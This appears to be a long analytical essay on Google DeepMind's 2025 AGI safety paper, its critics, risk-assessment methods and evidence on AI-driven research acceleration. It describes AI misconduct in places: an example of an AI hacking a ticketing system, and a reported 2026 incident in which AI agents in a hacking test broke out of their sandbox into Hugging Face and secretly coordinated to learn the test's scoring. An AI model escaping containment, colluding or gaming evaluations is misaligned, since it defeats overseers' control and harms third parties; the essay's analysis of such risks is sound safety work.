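# Khlaaf, Guzdial and Wachter on Google DeepMind's AGI safety paper

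## What DeepMind's paper says and what the three critics objected to

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by Shah, Irpan and colleagues, is a 145-page paper on how Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, intends to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) without causing catastrophic harm. AGI has no agreed definition. In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, the company's announcement of the paper on 2 April 2025, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) describe it as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, and write that it could arrive within the coming years. The paper's 30 authors include Rohin Shah, who is listed first, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist.

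Within two days, the technology news site TechCrunch reported objections from three researchers. Heidy Khlaaf said that AGI is too ill-defined to evaluate scientifically. Matthew Guzdial doubted that AI can improve itself recursively, and Sandra Wachter pointed to models that degrade when trained on their own outputs. These were short remarks to a reporter, not reviews of the paper, so the fuller arguments have to come from published work. How much each remark matters depends on what Shah and colleagues assume and leave out.

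### Which AI, and which harms

Shah and colleagues plan for a level of capability they call Exceptional AGI. It is Level 4 on a scale from an earlier company paper on "Levels of AGI", and it means an AI system that matches or exceeds the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. This is much more demanding than the definition in the company's announcement. Shah and colleagues offer the level as an illustration. They write that different harms require different capabilities, so no single level marks where the danger begins.

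Shah and colleagues focus on severe harms, meaning incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity. They leave the exact threshold open. A self-driving car crash falls below it, because human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes, and the permanent destruction of humanity is clearly above it. They write that society, not Google DeepMind, should decide about everything in between.

They then sort the routes to harm into four areas, which can overlap. One is misuse, in which a user deliberately has the AI system do harm against the developer's intent, such as a hacker using it to attack critical infrastructure. They propose that developers first test models for dangerous capabilities. If a model has them, the developer would train it to refuse harmful requests, monitor its use, restrict access and guard its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) against theft.

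Misalignment covers cases in which the system "knowingly" causes harm that the developer did not intend. "Knowingly" here means that the reason for the harmful output lies in the model or its training, so that someone could in principle find it there, for instance by training a probe on the model's internal activity. In an example from Dragan and colleagues, someone asks an AI system to book cinema tickets, and it hacks into the ticketing system to take seats other people already hold. The paper proposes two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI systems to help human overseers find flaws in AI outputs. In case that fails, they also treat the model as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions and constant monitoring.

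A mistake, unlike misalignment, is harm that the system lacked the information to foresee. For example, an AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Safety engineering, an older discipline used in fields such as nuclear power and aviation, identifies a system's hazards and reduces their likelihood and severity. Shah and colleagues set mistakes aside because they argue that this discipline has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI.

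They also set aside structural risks, which arise from the interaction of many people, organisations and AI systems, with no single one at fault. In one of their examples, AI generates most information and people find it hard to know what to trust. Such problems often require new norms or institutions, which a developer cannot supply alone. The paper therefore covers in depth only the technical side of misuse and misalignment, though its authors call governance "equally if not more important".

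### Preparing before the evidence is clear

For most risks of a new technology, Shah and colleagues favour an approach they call "observe and mitigate". A developer releases the technology in stages, watches for harm, and adds safety measures to address the harms it sees. Rules introduced too early can do more harm than good. In support, the authors cite airline deregulation, which they say brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe.

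Shah and colleagues argue that developers cannot wait for an incident before addressing severe harm, because the first incident may already be the catastrophe. They cite the Manhattan Project as a precedent. Its scientists worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule this out through theoretical analysis. But people who prepare for a capability that does not yet exist have little evidence to work from, and may develop safeguards that later prove infeasible or unnecessary. Shah and colleagues call this trade-off the "evidence dilemma", a term they take from the first International AI Safety Report.

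DeepMind's researchers propose research and safeguards now for risks where they can foresee how a dangerous capability might arise, and wait for more evidence on the rest. They defer superintelligence, for example, and AI systems that edit their own weights. The plan does cover AI systems that do the same kind of AI research as people.

This is a reasonable way to avoid both paralysis and planning for every imaginable danger. But it depends heavily on the authors' judgment of what is foreseeable, and a critic can fully accept the dilemma while disputing that judgment.

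### Five assumptions

The judgment rests on five assumptions about how AI will develop:

1. The current paradigm continues: developers will keep making AI more capable mainly by scaling up computation and data, and by finding algorithms that use both more efficiently.
2. There is no human ceiling: AI capabilities will not stop improving when they reach the level of the most capable people.
3. Timelines are uncertain: nobody can date the arrival of Exceptional AGI with confidence, but it is plausible by 2030.
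4. Progress may accelerate: AI systems that automate research could help to produce better AI systems, which would automate more research.
5. Progress is approximately continuous: general capabilities will not leap ahead of the computation, data and research effort that go into them, although progress could still be very fast by the calendar.

DeepMind's paper makes a weaker assumption about timelines than some of the coverage suggested. The headline of Nolan's (2025) report for Fortune, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*, presents the date as a prediction, but the text correctly says that the authors consider 2030 "plausible". They therefore argue that safety measures should be "anytime", meaning ready to add to existing training methods at short notice.

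Shah and colleagues cite forecasts of different things as evidence on dates. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Another forecast, for AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, had a median of 2040 and gave a 15% chance by 2030. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an 80% chance that an AI system would pass a demanding version of the Turing test by 2029. None of these is a forecast of Exceptional AGI, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that forecasters define advanced AI differently and sometimes imprecisely. They also cite an analysis of 95 older AI predictions, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. This evidence makes a good case for uncertainty but a less direct one for 2030.

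The continuity assumption matters for the evidence dilemma because deferring a risk is safe only if warning signs appear before the harm does. The paper's evidence for the assumption includes studies in which average scores across many tests rose fairly predictably as computation increased. Scores on single tasks sometimes jumped, but rarely from chance level to near-perfect in one step.

### The three objections

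The paper appeared as governments were losing interest in AI safety. Axios' *It's time to start preparing for AGI, Google says* contrasted it with the Paris AI Action Summit two months earlier, where US Vice President JD Vance had dismissed "hand-wringing about safety". Legg told Axios that AGI "can and should be regulated". Clark (2025), in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 407*, remarked on how short the timeline was for a "typically quite understated organization". The three critics focused more on whether the paper's premises were sound than on the politics.

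Khlaaf is a safety engineer and the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit. Her profile there lists safety audits of systems from drones to large nuclear power plants, and a doctorate in formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check software. According to the AI Now Institute's *How AI safety took a backseat to military money*, she was a senior systems safety engineer at OpenAI from late 2020 to mid-2021, while the company was developing a risk assessment framework for its coding tool Codex.

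In Nolan's report, Khlaaf calls AGI too loosely defined to be "rigorously evaluated scientifically". Her objection applies both to the choice to plan around Exceptional AGI and to the timelines assumption, because a date for AGI means little until someone has defined AGI. She made a similar point to CNN Business in September 2026, saying in a discussion of whether AI could wipe out humanity that scientific claims require falsifiability. The AI Now Institute reproduces the remark.

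In reply, a Google spokesperson told Fortune that "a strict definition is not central to our argument" and that the approach can apply to more than one definition of AGI. This is fair for much of the paper. Shah and colleagues write that their four risk areas apply to harms from AI in general, and their tests for misuse check for specific dangerous capabilities, whatever the system is called. But those tests also depend on definitions. Shah and colleagues give the example of a threshold at which a model can help an amateur build a bioweapon in a way that "meaningfully" increases the ability to cause severe harm. They concede that someone has to quantify "meaningfully" and decide which weapons count before anyone can test for that. Google's reply also does not help justify the 2030 date.

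Guzdial is a professor of computing science at the University of Alberta and holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a national research appointment. *Matthew Guzdial*, a profile by Amii, the Alberta institute where he is a fellow, describes his work on machine learning and creativity, much of it on video games. He studies how machine learning might move from predicting what has come before to creating new possibilities, a question close to whether AI can do original research.

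Guzdial doubts recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that produces better AI, which then does better research. His doubt bears on the paper's assumption that progress may accelerate. Shah and colleagues claim only that such a loop is plausible. They report that economists disagree widely about explosive growth and that the growth model they use is inconclusive. In a survey they cite, AI researchers gave a median probability of 20% to explosive growth within two years of machines outperforming people at every task. Someone who thinks the loop unlikely could still want a developer to prepare for it at odds like these. To overturn the assumption, Guzdial would have to make the case that the loop is impossible or too unlikely to plan for.

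Much of the plan would make sense even then. Restricting access to dangerous capabilities, for example, is worthwhile at any speed of progress. But the arguments for urgency and for handing safety research over to AI systems so that it can keep pace would be weaker.

Wachter, whose background is in law and ethics, is Professor of Technology and Regulation at the Oxford Internet Institute and also holds a Humboldt professorship at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany. The page for the Oxford institute's *Programme on the Governance of Emerging Technologies* describes her work on "careless speech", her term for plausible but inaccurate or misleading model output that harms shared knowledge over time. It also lists DeepMind among the funders of her research.

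Her point about models training on their own outputs bears first on the assumption that the current paradigm continues, which requires a growing supply of data. Shah and colleagues rely on a 2024 analysis which concluded that data would not limit training runs up to 2030, partly because the amount of text online is growing. If models write much of the new text, and training on it makes later models worse (researchers call this model collapse), that growth gives little assurance that there will be enough useful data. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist whom Nolan also cites, challenges the paradigm more directly. He has written that AI based on large language models cannot match human intelligence across all domains.

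Shah and colleagues write that if AI progress stalls, their approach fails "relatively gracefully", because AI systems would not become capable enough to cause the severe harms it addresses. Some of the research would be wasted, but nobody would be in greater danger as a result.

That answer does not address the decision to leave out structural risks, which Wachter's remark also concerns. The paper's list of those risks includes misinformation and a world where most information is AI-generated. These harms do not depend on AGI arriving, and a stall in progress would not remove them. On this reading, her objection is about priorities and would stand even if all five assumptions were true.

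### Critics who wanted more

Anthony Aguirre, co-founder and executive director of the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, found the paper too modest. He told Fortune that it was an "admirable effort" but that "much more is needed". He accepts the premises that Khlaaf and Guzdial question, and thinks AGI could arrive at almost any time and could rapidly improve itself. He also thinks developers are far closer to building such systems than to knowing how to control them, if control is possible at all. He considers a research agenda with many open problems a weak response to such a large danger.

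Another complaint was about the company more than the paper. One commenter on Google DeepMind's post about the paper on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, liked the plan but thought that safety at the company depended more on whether its leadership would accept moderately costly measures. Another commenter, responding to *On Google's Safety Plan*, a review by the blogger Zvi, suspected that an AI company would ignore or amend a published safety plan once it got in the way of building more capable systems. The paper cannot settle these outsiders' suspicions, because Shah and colleagues present it as a research roadmap, not a set of binding commitments.

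## Whether AGI is defined well enough to evaluate

Khlaaf's remark to Fortune was a single sentence, but she had published the reasoning behind it two years earlier, in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023). The paper sets out what an engineer has to know before calling an AI system safe. Most of it depends on the system's purpose, which the developers of general-purpose models leave unspecified.

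### From a hazard to a risk

Khlaaf begins by distinguishing safety from whether a system does what its makers want. In engineering, a system requirement states what a system should do. Safety means preventing the system from harming people, property or the environment, and a system can meet all its requirements and still cause harm. AI researchers often equate safety with alignment, which means making a system's goals and behaviour fit human values. Khlaaf considers alignment another system requirement, because it concerns what people want from the system. She argues that confusing alignment with safety lets developers "abdicate safety" by showing that a model does what they intended without asking what harm that intention could cause. Shah and colleagues are open to this criticism because they define both misuse and misalignment by what the developer intended.

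Khlaaf also distinguishes hazards from risks. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, and describing a risk requires estimating how severe and how likely that harm is. One of her examples is a skin cancer classifier whose training data contains too few patients with darker skin, so it may miss their cancers. She rates this 2B on a standard grid, meaning the second-highest severity and the second-highest frequency. Under her method, assessors would record each hazard, rate it, add a safeguard and rate it again, until no unacceptable risk remained.

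These ratings make sense only for a particular use. Engineers of self-driving cars therefore write an operational design domain, which describes the conditions in which the system should behave properly. A car that can safely drive itself on a highway in clear weather may be dangerous on city streets. General models such as GPT-3 have no such description, and people can use them for almost anything. Khlaaf calls evaluating their risk "intractable" for this reason. She points out that aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements, and that no standard method exists for approving a "generic" vehicle. She proposes assessing risk separately for each intended use of a model.

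### A lane change and an AGI

Khlaaf illustrates the method with a self-driving car approaching a turn. The system requirement is that the car gets into the correct lane, and the hazard is a collision with someone already in it. Her safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, decelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A driver braking at that rate slows by about 7 km/h every second.

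An engineer can test this by putting the car on a highway in clear weather, measuring how sharply the drivers around it have to react, and counting how often it breaks the limit. The count helps estimate how likely a collision is, and the speeds help estimate how severe it would be. A regulator can then compare these estimates with the risk it is willing to accept.

The same steps are much harder to apply to Exceptional AGI, which is defined by the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The definition covers non-physical tasks but does not list them. Translating contracts, reading X-rays and finding flaws in software are all non-physical, and they go wrong in very different ways. It is also unclear who counts as a skilled adult. The best 1% of radiologists read X-rays far better than the best 1% of university graduates. A percentile also ranks skill without giving a failure rate. A system could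 outperform 99 out of 100 experts on average and still make a disastrous error in one case in a thousand, perhaps one that no expert would make.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, finds similar gaps in definitions that compare AI with the average human, which don't specify which humans, which tasks or what conditions. The paper tests the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Of five families of definition, only the one based on task performance supported the claim. Three did not, and the economic family was inconclusive without evidence that AI was replacing workers. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, using sources from 2024 and 2025, so the exact tally matters less than the finding that different definitions give different results for the same systems.

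The exercise is a little unfair to Shah and colleagues, who did not offer the level as a test. Khlaaf's own method is also incomplete. An operational design domain makes the list of hazards manageable but does not provide their probabilities. She leaves estimating those outside the scope of her paper and calls it an open problem, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns.

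### How safe is safe enough

Even with good probabilities, someone has to decide which risks are acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that AI companies have taken over this decision. Their paper came out the same month as DeepMind's and is mostly about military uses of AI. They define a risk threshold as the level above which people must act on a risk and below which they may accept it.

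They take Chauncey Starr as their model, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper bound of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people already accept in everyday life. He thought technologists in a democracy should supply the numbers and leave the decision to society.

The bound does not transfer easily to the harms that worry DeepMind. An accident with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing everyone would also average 100 deaths a year per million people, and few people would call that acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West distinguish individual risk, which is one person's chance of dying in a year, from societal risk, which is the probability of an event that kills many people at once. They write that democracies use a mix of both. There is no agreed threshold for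 AI on either scale.

DeepMind's researchers would let society set the threshold for severe harm, but in practice companies want a large role. Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic favour standards that the industry develops alongside government oversight. Khlaaf took the opposite view that month in a Nature op-ed (listed in the AI Now Institute's press coverage), writing that AI companies should face independent oversight and meaningful penalties, as airlines and banks do.

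Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse AI developers of "safety revisionism", by which they mean keeping the vocabulary of safety engineering while replacing its methods with vaguer ones. One of their examples is the safety case, traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific application in a defined environment. The threshold is set first, and the safety case shows that the system meets it. They write that DeepMind reverses this in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, by using the safety case to set a target.

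Shah and colleagues come closer to the traditional meaning of a safety case. They describe it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe, but they leave out the application and the environment. They propose two kinds. In one, the developer argues that a model lacks the capability to cause harm. In the other, the model has the capability, and the developer uses red-teaming to argue that the safeguards are good enough.

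Red-teaming is another term whose meaning has changed. In cybersecurity, it means staging a realistic attack to test how well an organisation detects and responds to it. AI developers use it to mean probing a model for harmful outputs and then adjusting its safeguards. Khlaaf and Myers West say that this is closer to stress testing, and that it cannot show a system is safe when nobody has specified the context of use. They add that the resulting safeguards have repeatedly proved brittle. Shah and colleagues partly agree, writing that red-teaming can measure how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability (a hazard, in Khlaaf's terms), but that relating this to overall risk needs more research.

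The accusation about motives fits DeepMind's paper less well. Khlaaf and Myers West mainly attack people who use an arms race with China to justify lower standards, whereas Shah and colleagues want shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom.

### AGI as a goal for the whole field

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) extend the complaint beyond safety in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*. They describe six "traps" that make it hard for researchers to choose good goals, three of which directly affect evaluation.

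The first is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same word and assume they mean the same thing. OpenAI publicly defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. But according to press reports in December 2024, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft defined it as AI systems that can generate at least $100 billion in profits. A system could plausibly satisfy either definition without satisfying the other.

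Vague goals also lead to bad experiments. If researchers have not defined "language understanding", they cannot tell whether a high test score demonstrates it, and they can interpret almost any result as support afterwards.

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call the third trap "generality debt", by analogy with software shortcuts that programmers have to repair later. Developers fall into it when they rely on a tool's flexibility to postpone deciding what it is for. The authors list eight meanings of generality in machine learning, including the variety of tasks a system performs and whether it has seen similar data before. They also cite the argument that nobody can test a system under standard operating conditions if its makers advertise it for any environment. Khlaaf makes a very similar point about operational design domains.

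They consider the reply that researchers should simply define AGI better. They give some credit to DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which openly examines the disagreements. But they think that a single goal for the field conflicts with pursuing many specific ones, and that the word encourages hype however carefully anyone defines it. They admit they cannot rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps.

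This is a better argument against trying to build AGI than against preparing for it. If companies are spending heavily to build very general systems, someone should work out what could go wrong, even if the goal is confused. But DeepMind is trying to build AGI as well as preparing for it, so it can't use this reply to excuse the confused goal.

### What DeepMind and others can measure

The paper's method for evaluating misuse risk partly supports Google's reply that it does not need a strict definition of AGI. DeepMind's researchers start with a realistic scenario in which someone could cause severe harm, specifying the attacker, the capability they would need and how they would use it. They then build a set of tasks that require the capability and choose the score at which misuse becomes possible. They argue that a model scoring below this needs no safeguards against that kind of misuse.

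This is much closer to Khlaaf's method than the definition of Exceptional AGI is, because it specifies a user, a use and a harm. It also covers misuse, which an assessment of each intended use could easily miss, since a hacker will not stay within the operational design domain. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that misuse of new technology is an old problem and that broad capability tests do not examine hazards in a particular context, though they accept that systematic safety thinking can make such tests more useful. Aguilera Briones criticizes AGI's definitions but also accepts that research on how AI systems behave and what risks they pose can proceed without the label.

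Others have tried to make AGI itself measurable. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks works at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the 33 authors include the sceptic Gary Marcus. They divide intelligence into ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score, following a theory that psychologists use to design intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

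The definition makes "GPT-5 is AGI" a checkable claim, and by this definition the claim is false. This weakens the idea that AGI is too vague for any scientific test, though one can dispute the equal weights.

The definition by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't provide the risk assessment that Khlaaf wants, because it measures abilities rather than hazards. They also warn that their score does not directly predict automation. A system with full marks for everything except long-term memory storage would score 90% and fall short of AGI, yet it might be extremely useful to a hacker. Their standard, a well-educated adult, is also far lower than DeepMind's, which is the 99th percentile of skilled adults.

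The need for better measurement is common ground. In *Flying blind into the AI age*, the Oxford researchers Osborne and Barez (2026) call for better tools to evaluate the safety of advanced AI.

### Whether forecasts have to be falsifiable

Khlaaf demands that claims about AGI be falsifiable, not just that AGI be defined. She told CNN that being open to disproof keeps scientific claims from resembling religious arguments.

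Some of DeepMind's claims can be tested. If its researchers say that a model cannot help with a certain kind of attack, an independent tester can prove them wrong by getting it to help. The assumption that progress is continuous can also be tested, at least roughly, because a sudden leap in general capabilities would count against it. The assumption that AGI by 2030 is "plausible" cannot be tested in this way, because it could have been true in 2025 even if 2031 arrives without AGI.

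In *AI safety "isn't scientific" but that doesn't matter much* (2026), the blogger Andy Masley grants that the larger claims are untestable but thinks this matters little. Masley compares predictions of existential risk from AI to forecasts of a war with China and to nuclear deterrence theory, which nobody can test as a physicist tests a hypothesis but which governments still have to make policy about. Masley adds that "unscientific" can mean either untestable or contrary to established science, as homeopathy is, and that critics often move from the first meaning to the second without noticing.

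Masley also doubts that single experiments refute good theories. A physicist who saw an object change speed with no known force acting on it would look for an unknown force before giving up Newton's first law. He says climate change deniers have used the strict view of falsifiability to dismiss climate science.

Masley does not mention Khlaaf, and most of Khlaaf's argument does not depend on the confusion Masley describes. She objects to missing definitions and evidence, although her comparison with religion comes close to that confusion. A forecast can be untestable today and still deserve attention, but that does not establish how much attention it deserves or which safeguards to adopt.

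Davila Montenegro (2026), in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, suggests a more practical standard, in which forecasters clearly define the event, state their assumptions and explain which observations would change the forecast. This seems right for severe harm, where waiting for a decisive test could mean waiting for the disaster. Nuclear engineers can't wait for a meltdown either, but they can estimate the risk from the measured failure rates of parts. Khlaaf says AI models lack this kind of data.

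In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object on philosophical grounds to limiting AI safety to engineering. They argue that the field should include any research that aims to reduce harm from AI, and that accepting only the methods of safety engineering would exclude theoretical work on whether AI systems would seek power, as well as many proposals for regulation. They are equally critical of researchers who restrict the field to catastrophes. Their argument gives a reason not to dismiss speculative work, but a company still needs the kind of evidence Khlaaf describes to show that a particular system is safe.

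### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack when hundreds of them broke out of the test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Khlaaf told Bloomberg that "ordinary security engineering" would have stopped the agents well before they reached Hugging Face's data. In an interview posted by the AI Now Institute, she blamed OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the incident. She also said in that interview that talk of autonomous models benefits OpenAI by shifting responsibility away from the company and making its products look unstoppable.

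In August 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published a brief investigation of the agents' behaviour. It found that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. They seemed to do this mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked.

Khlaaf's reading explains why the agents could get out and identifies what OpenAI should fix. It also shows the strength of her method, because the test had a definite purpose and boundary, and an engineer could have listed "agents cross the boundary" as a hazard without defining AGI. METR's reading explains why the agents tried to get out and how so many came to act together, which a list of missing security measures cannot explain.

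The two conflict mainly over the word "motive". Khlaaf denies that the models have autonomy or intent. An engineer can use METR's finding without settling that question, by treating the motive as a pattern in behaviour in which agents in a scored test may look for the scoring. How often they do so and whether they recruit others affect how likely a breach is and how strong the barriers have to be. Khlaaf's 2023 paper left those likelihoods for others to estimate.

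## Whether AI can drive its own improvement

People use "recursive self-improvement" for claims of very different strength. The mildest is that AI speeds up AI research, as faster computers do. A stronger claim is that the speed-up feeds back, because faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research further. The strongest is that this feedback makes each improvement arrive sooner than the last. AI could speed up research without any feedback, for instance if it only helped with routine coding. Feedback could fade out if each improvement were much harder to find than the one before.

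Guzdial does not appear to have developed his doubt in any published paper, talk or interview, so it is unclear which of these claims he rejects. Other sceptics have given fuller arguments. In July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that people were now in "the singularity", the point at which AI surpasses humans and improves itself too quickly for them to control. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter replied in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) that today's models cannot make themselves smarter. A model's weights stay fixed while it runs, so the model that broke into Hugging Face learned nothing from doing so. People have to start another training run to improve it.

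This is true, but DeepMind's paper does not rely on models that edit their own weights. Shah and colleagues expect AI to do AI research as people do, by working on the next systems, so the feedback loop they describe can run even if no single model ever changes. Riemer and Peter's observation that people still start each training run is more relevant, because Shah and colleagues assume in their mathematics that AI does all the research.

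### The growth model in DeepMind's paper

Shah and colleagues borrow a 1995 model of economic growth by the economist Charles Jones:

growth rate of A = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, I is the research effort to improve it, and θ is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves, and the exponent λ describes how much progress speeds up with more effort.

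They then suppose that AI does all the research and that the amount of computing hardware, c, is fixed. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much AI research, so I = cA. With this substitution, the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore speeds up as the software improves if λ is larger than β, or equivalently if the ratio r = λ/β, called the returns to research, is above 1. Growth is then hyperbolic, which means that A goes to infinity at a finite date.

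Setting β = 1 makes r equal to λ and the arithmetic easy. At λ = 0.83, each doubling of efficiency takes about 12% longer than the last. At λ = 1.2, each takes about 13% less time. If the first doubling takes a year, the two cases soon separate:

| r (with β = 1) | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | 1.6 years | 2.9 years | 18 years |
| 1.0 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
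| 1.2 | 0.6 years | 0.3 years | 5.8 years |

At λ = 1.2, software efficiency would double endlessly within about 7.7 years. At λ = 0.83, there is feedback but it does not run away, although software still becomes a thousand times more efficient in 18 years. The times also depend on β, so the table illustrates the threshold and is not a forecast.

Shah and colleagues take measured values of r from a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and co-authors. The best data come from computer chess, where r was 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15. That is only slightly more than one standard error below the threshold of 1, so the chess data cannot rule out runaway growth. In computer vision, reinforcement learning and two other areas with poorer data, the median estimates were above 1, but the difference was not statistically significant. These results support the DeepMind paper's claim that runaway growth is plausible,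 but they would not support a stronger claim.

Shah and colleagues also admit that the model leaves out experiments. Researchers have to test their ideas, often on large amounts of computing hardware, and adding AI researchers does not add chips. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) uses a simple model in which labour and computing power for experiments matter equally. Under that assumption, if the hardware for experiments stays fixed, doubling the AI labour in the equation above raises research effort by only about 41%, and r has to exceed 2 before growth runs away. The threshold would be lower if better software also reduced the computing power experiments need. Shah and colleagues also note an error in the other direction, because developers would probably keep buying chips.

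Among the researchers they cite, William Nordhaus thinks economic growth of 20% a year is at least a century off, while in Tom Davidson's model, AI goes from a fifth of human cognitive work to nearly all of it in about three years. But AI's improvement of its own software could keep accelerating inside a few companies long before it had much effect on national output, so forecasts for the whole economy are weak evidence for or against this.

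### Why growth might not last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the strongest claim, that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that this requires very fast growth over a long period and that such growth is rare, so the claim's advocates owe unusually strong evidence. He does not argue that such an outcome is impossible.

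One of Thorstad's examples is a 1960 model that fitted hyperbolic growth to world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. Population did grow hyperbolically for much of the twentieth century, but then its growth slowed. Thorstad thinks people who extend AI trends in the same way are likely to make the same mistake.

He also argues that good ideas become harder to find because the easier ones are found first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, but by the 2000s it led to fewer than one. The capacity of computer chips kept doubling about every two years from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies put more money and people into research as its productivity fell by a factor of eighteen.

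This is a good reason to expect a high β, but the growth model already includes β. Chip companies had to hire their extra researchers, whereas in a fully automated loop each improvement in software supplies more research labour. Falling productivity stops the loop from running away only if productivity falls faster than the labour grows, and Erdil's estimates don't settle whether it does.

Thorstad can fairly demand strong evidence from anyone who predicts a singularity. That demand is a weaker objection to Shah and colleagues, who say only that developers should plan for rapid acceleration because it could happen.

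### How long each cycle takes

Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, finds a different problem with runaway growth. AI improves in steps, but the standard equation treats improvement as continuous. Someone has to design a new system, train it and put it to work before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

Ord illustrates why this matters with a toy example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years. Because the researchers run on those computers, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. In this model, the doublings take four years in total, at which point speed becomes infinite.

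Ord proves that this kind of stepwise growth reaches infinity at a finite date only if capability grows without limit over the cycles and the generation times add up to a finite total. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on have a finite total, but times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do not. If generation time has any minimum, however short, there is no singularity, even if each new system improves on the last by a larger and larger factor.

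A minimum time for each round of improvement seems very likely. Ord gives rough durations for several loops: decades to replace the machines that print the most advanced chips, months to design better pretraining (the first and largest stage of a model's training), and seconds to adjust the software around a model. The fast loops cover only a small part of what makes AI better, so they would probably soon run out of improvements. In the example with r = 1.2, the twentieth doubling would take about 26 days. A developer that needed months to train each model could keep up with that pace only if each new model were far more than twice as efficient as the last.

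Ord expects growth to accelerate as AI takes over work that people do slowly, settle at a fast exponential rate, and eventually level off. It could level off for many reasons, including a lack of suitable training data. He warns that measurements of r over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity, because the outcome depends on returns that nobody has measured yet.

This is the best argument against a literal singularity, but it gives little reason to worry less about safety. Ord points out that AI that made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, would produce a decade of progress every year.

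### How much AI is speeding up Anthropic

When DeepMind published its paper in April 2025, much of this was theory. Since then Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has given METR unusual access to its internal data. Over eleven weeks ending in October 2026, a small METR team interviewed about 15 employees and examined figures on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

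The public evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give anything from 1.1 times, which would be hardly any acceleration, to 2.9 times. Adding other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4.

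METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic's pace would have risen by about a fifth without help from AI. METR thinks other factors mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic credited people rather than AI assistance with the gains it could identify in its Mythos model.

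Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for the 80% figure, saying it could help other developers move faster. Still, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team did not expect to find substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

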